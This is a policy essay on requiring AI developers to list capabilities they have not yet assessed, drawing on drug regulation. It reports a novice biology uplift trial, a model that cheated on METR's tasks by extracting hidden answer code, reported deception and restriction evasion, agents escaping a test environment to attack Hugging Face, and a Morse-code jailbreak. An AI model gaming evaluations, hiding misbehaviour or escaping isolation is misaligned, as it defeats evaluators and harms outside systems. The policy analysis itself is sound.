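Developers worry that a model could guide someone with no training through the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76).

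For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked by themselves on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. The final product was a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy and that is not known to cause disease. The main question was how many would complete all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the AI models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

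Other results give some reason for suspicion. In the AI group, 69% of people grew the cells, against 55% in the internet group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA to use.

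The trial tested models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and some participants made little use of them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with a 2026 model. The entry for a new model might therefore look like this (the study and dates are invented):

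| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Unassessed capability | Helping people without laboratory training to produce a virus |
| Reason for suspicion | Strong scores on biology tests; faster progress by the AI group in the 2025 trial |
| Why existing tests are too weak | The trial used older models and could not rule out a doubling of success |
| Study | A randomised trial with current models, safeguards off, using a harmless virus |
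| Until then | The developer keeps its strictest biological safeguards on |
| Due date | Nine months after release |
| Settled if | The trial confirms a large improvement, or rules out a doubling |

If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes comprehensive studies of AI's effect on weapons development as rare, expensive and legally constrained, so few companies would want to run such a trial alone. They could share one, as drug companies share pregnancy registries. Hong and colleagues already tested models from three companies together, with part of the money coming from an industry body. Researchers could also use fewer people if they measured how many steps each person completed,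 although partial progress matters less than a finished virus.

### A second entry: long tasks without supervision

The second capability is working alone on tasks that would take a skilled person days or weeks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do by themselves, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

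Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
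| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The first estimate is about a day and a half of work. The top of the last interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. Drug companies reason similarly when they predict a new medicine's effects from those of related medicines. This reasoning may be enough to decide on a release, but how long a task Sol can complete remains unknown.

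A developer could list the capability as "completing projects that take a skilled person a full working week". Testers would consider the question settled only if the estimate fell on the same side of 40 hours however they counted the cheating. Sol's results don't settle it, because the first estimate is below 40 hours and the others are above it.

The study would need longer tasks with fewer loopholes, and people to do them for comparison. If three people attempted each of 30 new 80-hour tasks, the work would take 7,200 hours, or about 12 weeks for a team of 15. Testers could also vary the instructions, since METR suspects that the wording affects how often a model cheats. A due date three or four months after release would be realistic. Until then, the developer could limit how long the model works without a person checking it.

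This case also shows why an independent reviewer is needed. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A law could give evaluators the right to report their conclusions to the regulator without the developer's approval.

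METR's findings are also a reason not to remove entries too easily. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught them, but said it might worry more if a future model showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it.

### No agreed catalogue of capabilities

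A drug company knows to check for harm to the liver, heart and kidneys. Carpenter and Ezell point out that doctors have described such harms for decades and know how to measure them, whereas AI could cause harms that nobody has yet imagined. A required list of unassessed capabilities would therefore leave out any that the developer had never thought of.

Drug plans have the same limit, and the EU relies on general surveillance for the rest. An AI catalogue is much less complete, but even a provisional one can expose obvious gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared public AI benchmarks with 13 capabilities taken from EU rules. It found no questions on three of them, including AI research and development, and only five on autonomy. This count required a catalogue, though developers may have tested these capabilities privately.

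The regulator could revise the catalogue every six months and let outside researchers propose additions. When one developer discovers a new dangerous capability, the others would then have to say whether they had tested for it.

### Models that change after release

Unlike a tablet, an AI model can gain capabilities after release that its developer never tested, because people can give it new tools or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Researchers also discover capabilities in unchanged models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that was found, only after release, to provide bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code.

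The developer can partly address this by recording the setup it tested. A result for a model without internet access would not count for the same model with internet access. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested repeating a lighter risk assessment about every three months, and before any large update, to account for new ways to enhance a model. The developer could review the list each time. Gottheimer's bill similarly requires a new government review after a substantial modification.

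A developer cannot test every tool its customers build. It could test the model with the most powerful tools available to the public and monitor how customers use it, much as drug companies study off-label prescribing. Such monitoring works only while the model runs on computers the developer controls.

### Models that last for months

OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. By the time a nine-month laboratory trial produced results, many customers would have stopped using the model it tested. Hong and colleagues published almost eight months after starting their trial, and by then developers had released newer models.

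One remedy is to keep a single list for each family of models. In the EU, one risk management plan covers all of a company's products with the same active substance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise covers Sol, the cheaper Terra and the still cheaper Luna. If testers find that Sol lacks a capability, Luna probably lacks it too. The comparison with medicines is imperfect because the developer may train the three models differently, so the list should note any important differences.

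When a new model family replaces an old one, its list would start with every question still open on the old list, and each question would keep its original due date. Otherwise a developer could avoid a deadline by releasing a new family before that date.

An older model's test results can also be evidence about a newer model, mainly when they show that the older one had the capability. If a 2025 model greatly helped novices in the laboratory, a more capable successor probably does too, and the developer should add safeguards without waiting for another trial. If the older model made no difference, the newer one might still help them.

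### Telling attackers where to look

If a developer publishes that it has never tested its model for a certain kind of cyberattack, criminals might try using the model for that attack. But the entry would not reveal whether the model can do it, and criminals can experiment without reading any list. Disclosing a gap in the safeguards is more sensitive, because an entry such as "We have not tested our filter in Hungarian" is close to an instruction for getting around the filter.

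The developer could therefore write two versions. The public one would name the capability in general terms and give the due date, and the regulator's copy would contain the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly allows an outside party to vouch for information about test results that would be unsafe to publish. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each kind of information, and intend their framework for both public documents and private reports to regulators.

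Developers would be tempted to withhold too much from the public version. To discourage this, the rules could require them to get the regulator's approval for each entry they withhold and to state in the public version how many they have withheld.

### Long lists and liability

A developer's lawyers might want to list every capability they can think of, so that after an accident the company could point to the relevant entry and say it had warned everyone. Readers would then have to search hundreds of entries for the few that matter, as they did with the overlong drug lists before 2017.

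Requiring a study for each entry would make such padding expensive. A law could also state that listing a gap is no defence if the model causes harm. American courts have long been reluctant to excuse a company just because its competitors were equally careless. In a 1932 case, the owners of two tugboats were liable for lost cargo partly because the boats had no working radios, even though most tugs had none.

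But if listing offers no protection, lawyers may prefer a very short list, because an entry proves that the company knew about the gap. The law could reduce this problem by penalising developers for gaps they should have listed but didn't, and not for declared gaps if the study is on time. Victims could still sue in either case. Developers would still have some incentive to stay ignorant of gaps, which is another reason to let the reviewer add entries.

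### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model uses to compute its output. Anyone can then copy the model and fine-tune it to remove the safeguards. If a study later finds a dangerous capability, the developer cannot recall the copies, whereas a drug company can stop selling a medicine and recall unused packs.

The developer of an open-weight model would have to resolve the most serious entries before publishing the weights. It should test a version without safeguards, because somebody will soon make one. It could also offer the model through its own service for a few months while it completes the studies, then publish the weights. This would delay access to the weights for researchers and small companies, who gain most from open models.

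Studies after release would still have some value. Anyone can test an open model, so the answer may come sooner. A warning would also give others time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model can find. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted platforms that host models to remove harmful ones. That would slow the spread but would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

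### Harm before release

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the attack began inside an OpenAI test that prompted models to pursue advanced hacking, and that it involved a model OpenAI had not released. A list due on the day of release would therefore have come too late.

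A law can easily fail to cover this kind of incident. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, two members of Congress responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a shutdown of dangerous systems. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast describes the bill, it might not have applied to this breach.

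Drug regulators deal with early risks through a separate process, before the risk management plan. In the United States, as Carpenter and Ezell note, a company must have a drug registered with the FDA as an investigational new drug while it is under study. An AI developer could similarly draw up a first list before its staff begin using a powerful new model, and send it to the regulator in confidence. Staff would have to assume that the model had every capability on the list until tests showed otherwise.

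In the Hugging Face case, such a list might have included "breaking out of a test environment and attacking outside systems". Staff would then have had a reason to check the isolation before starting a test that encouraged hacking. The entry might still not have prevented the attack, because the weakness was partly in the test environment. The first list should therefore cover untested safeguards as well as untested capabilities.
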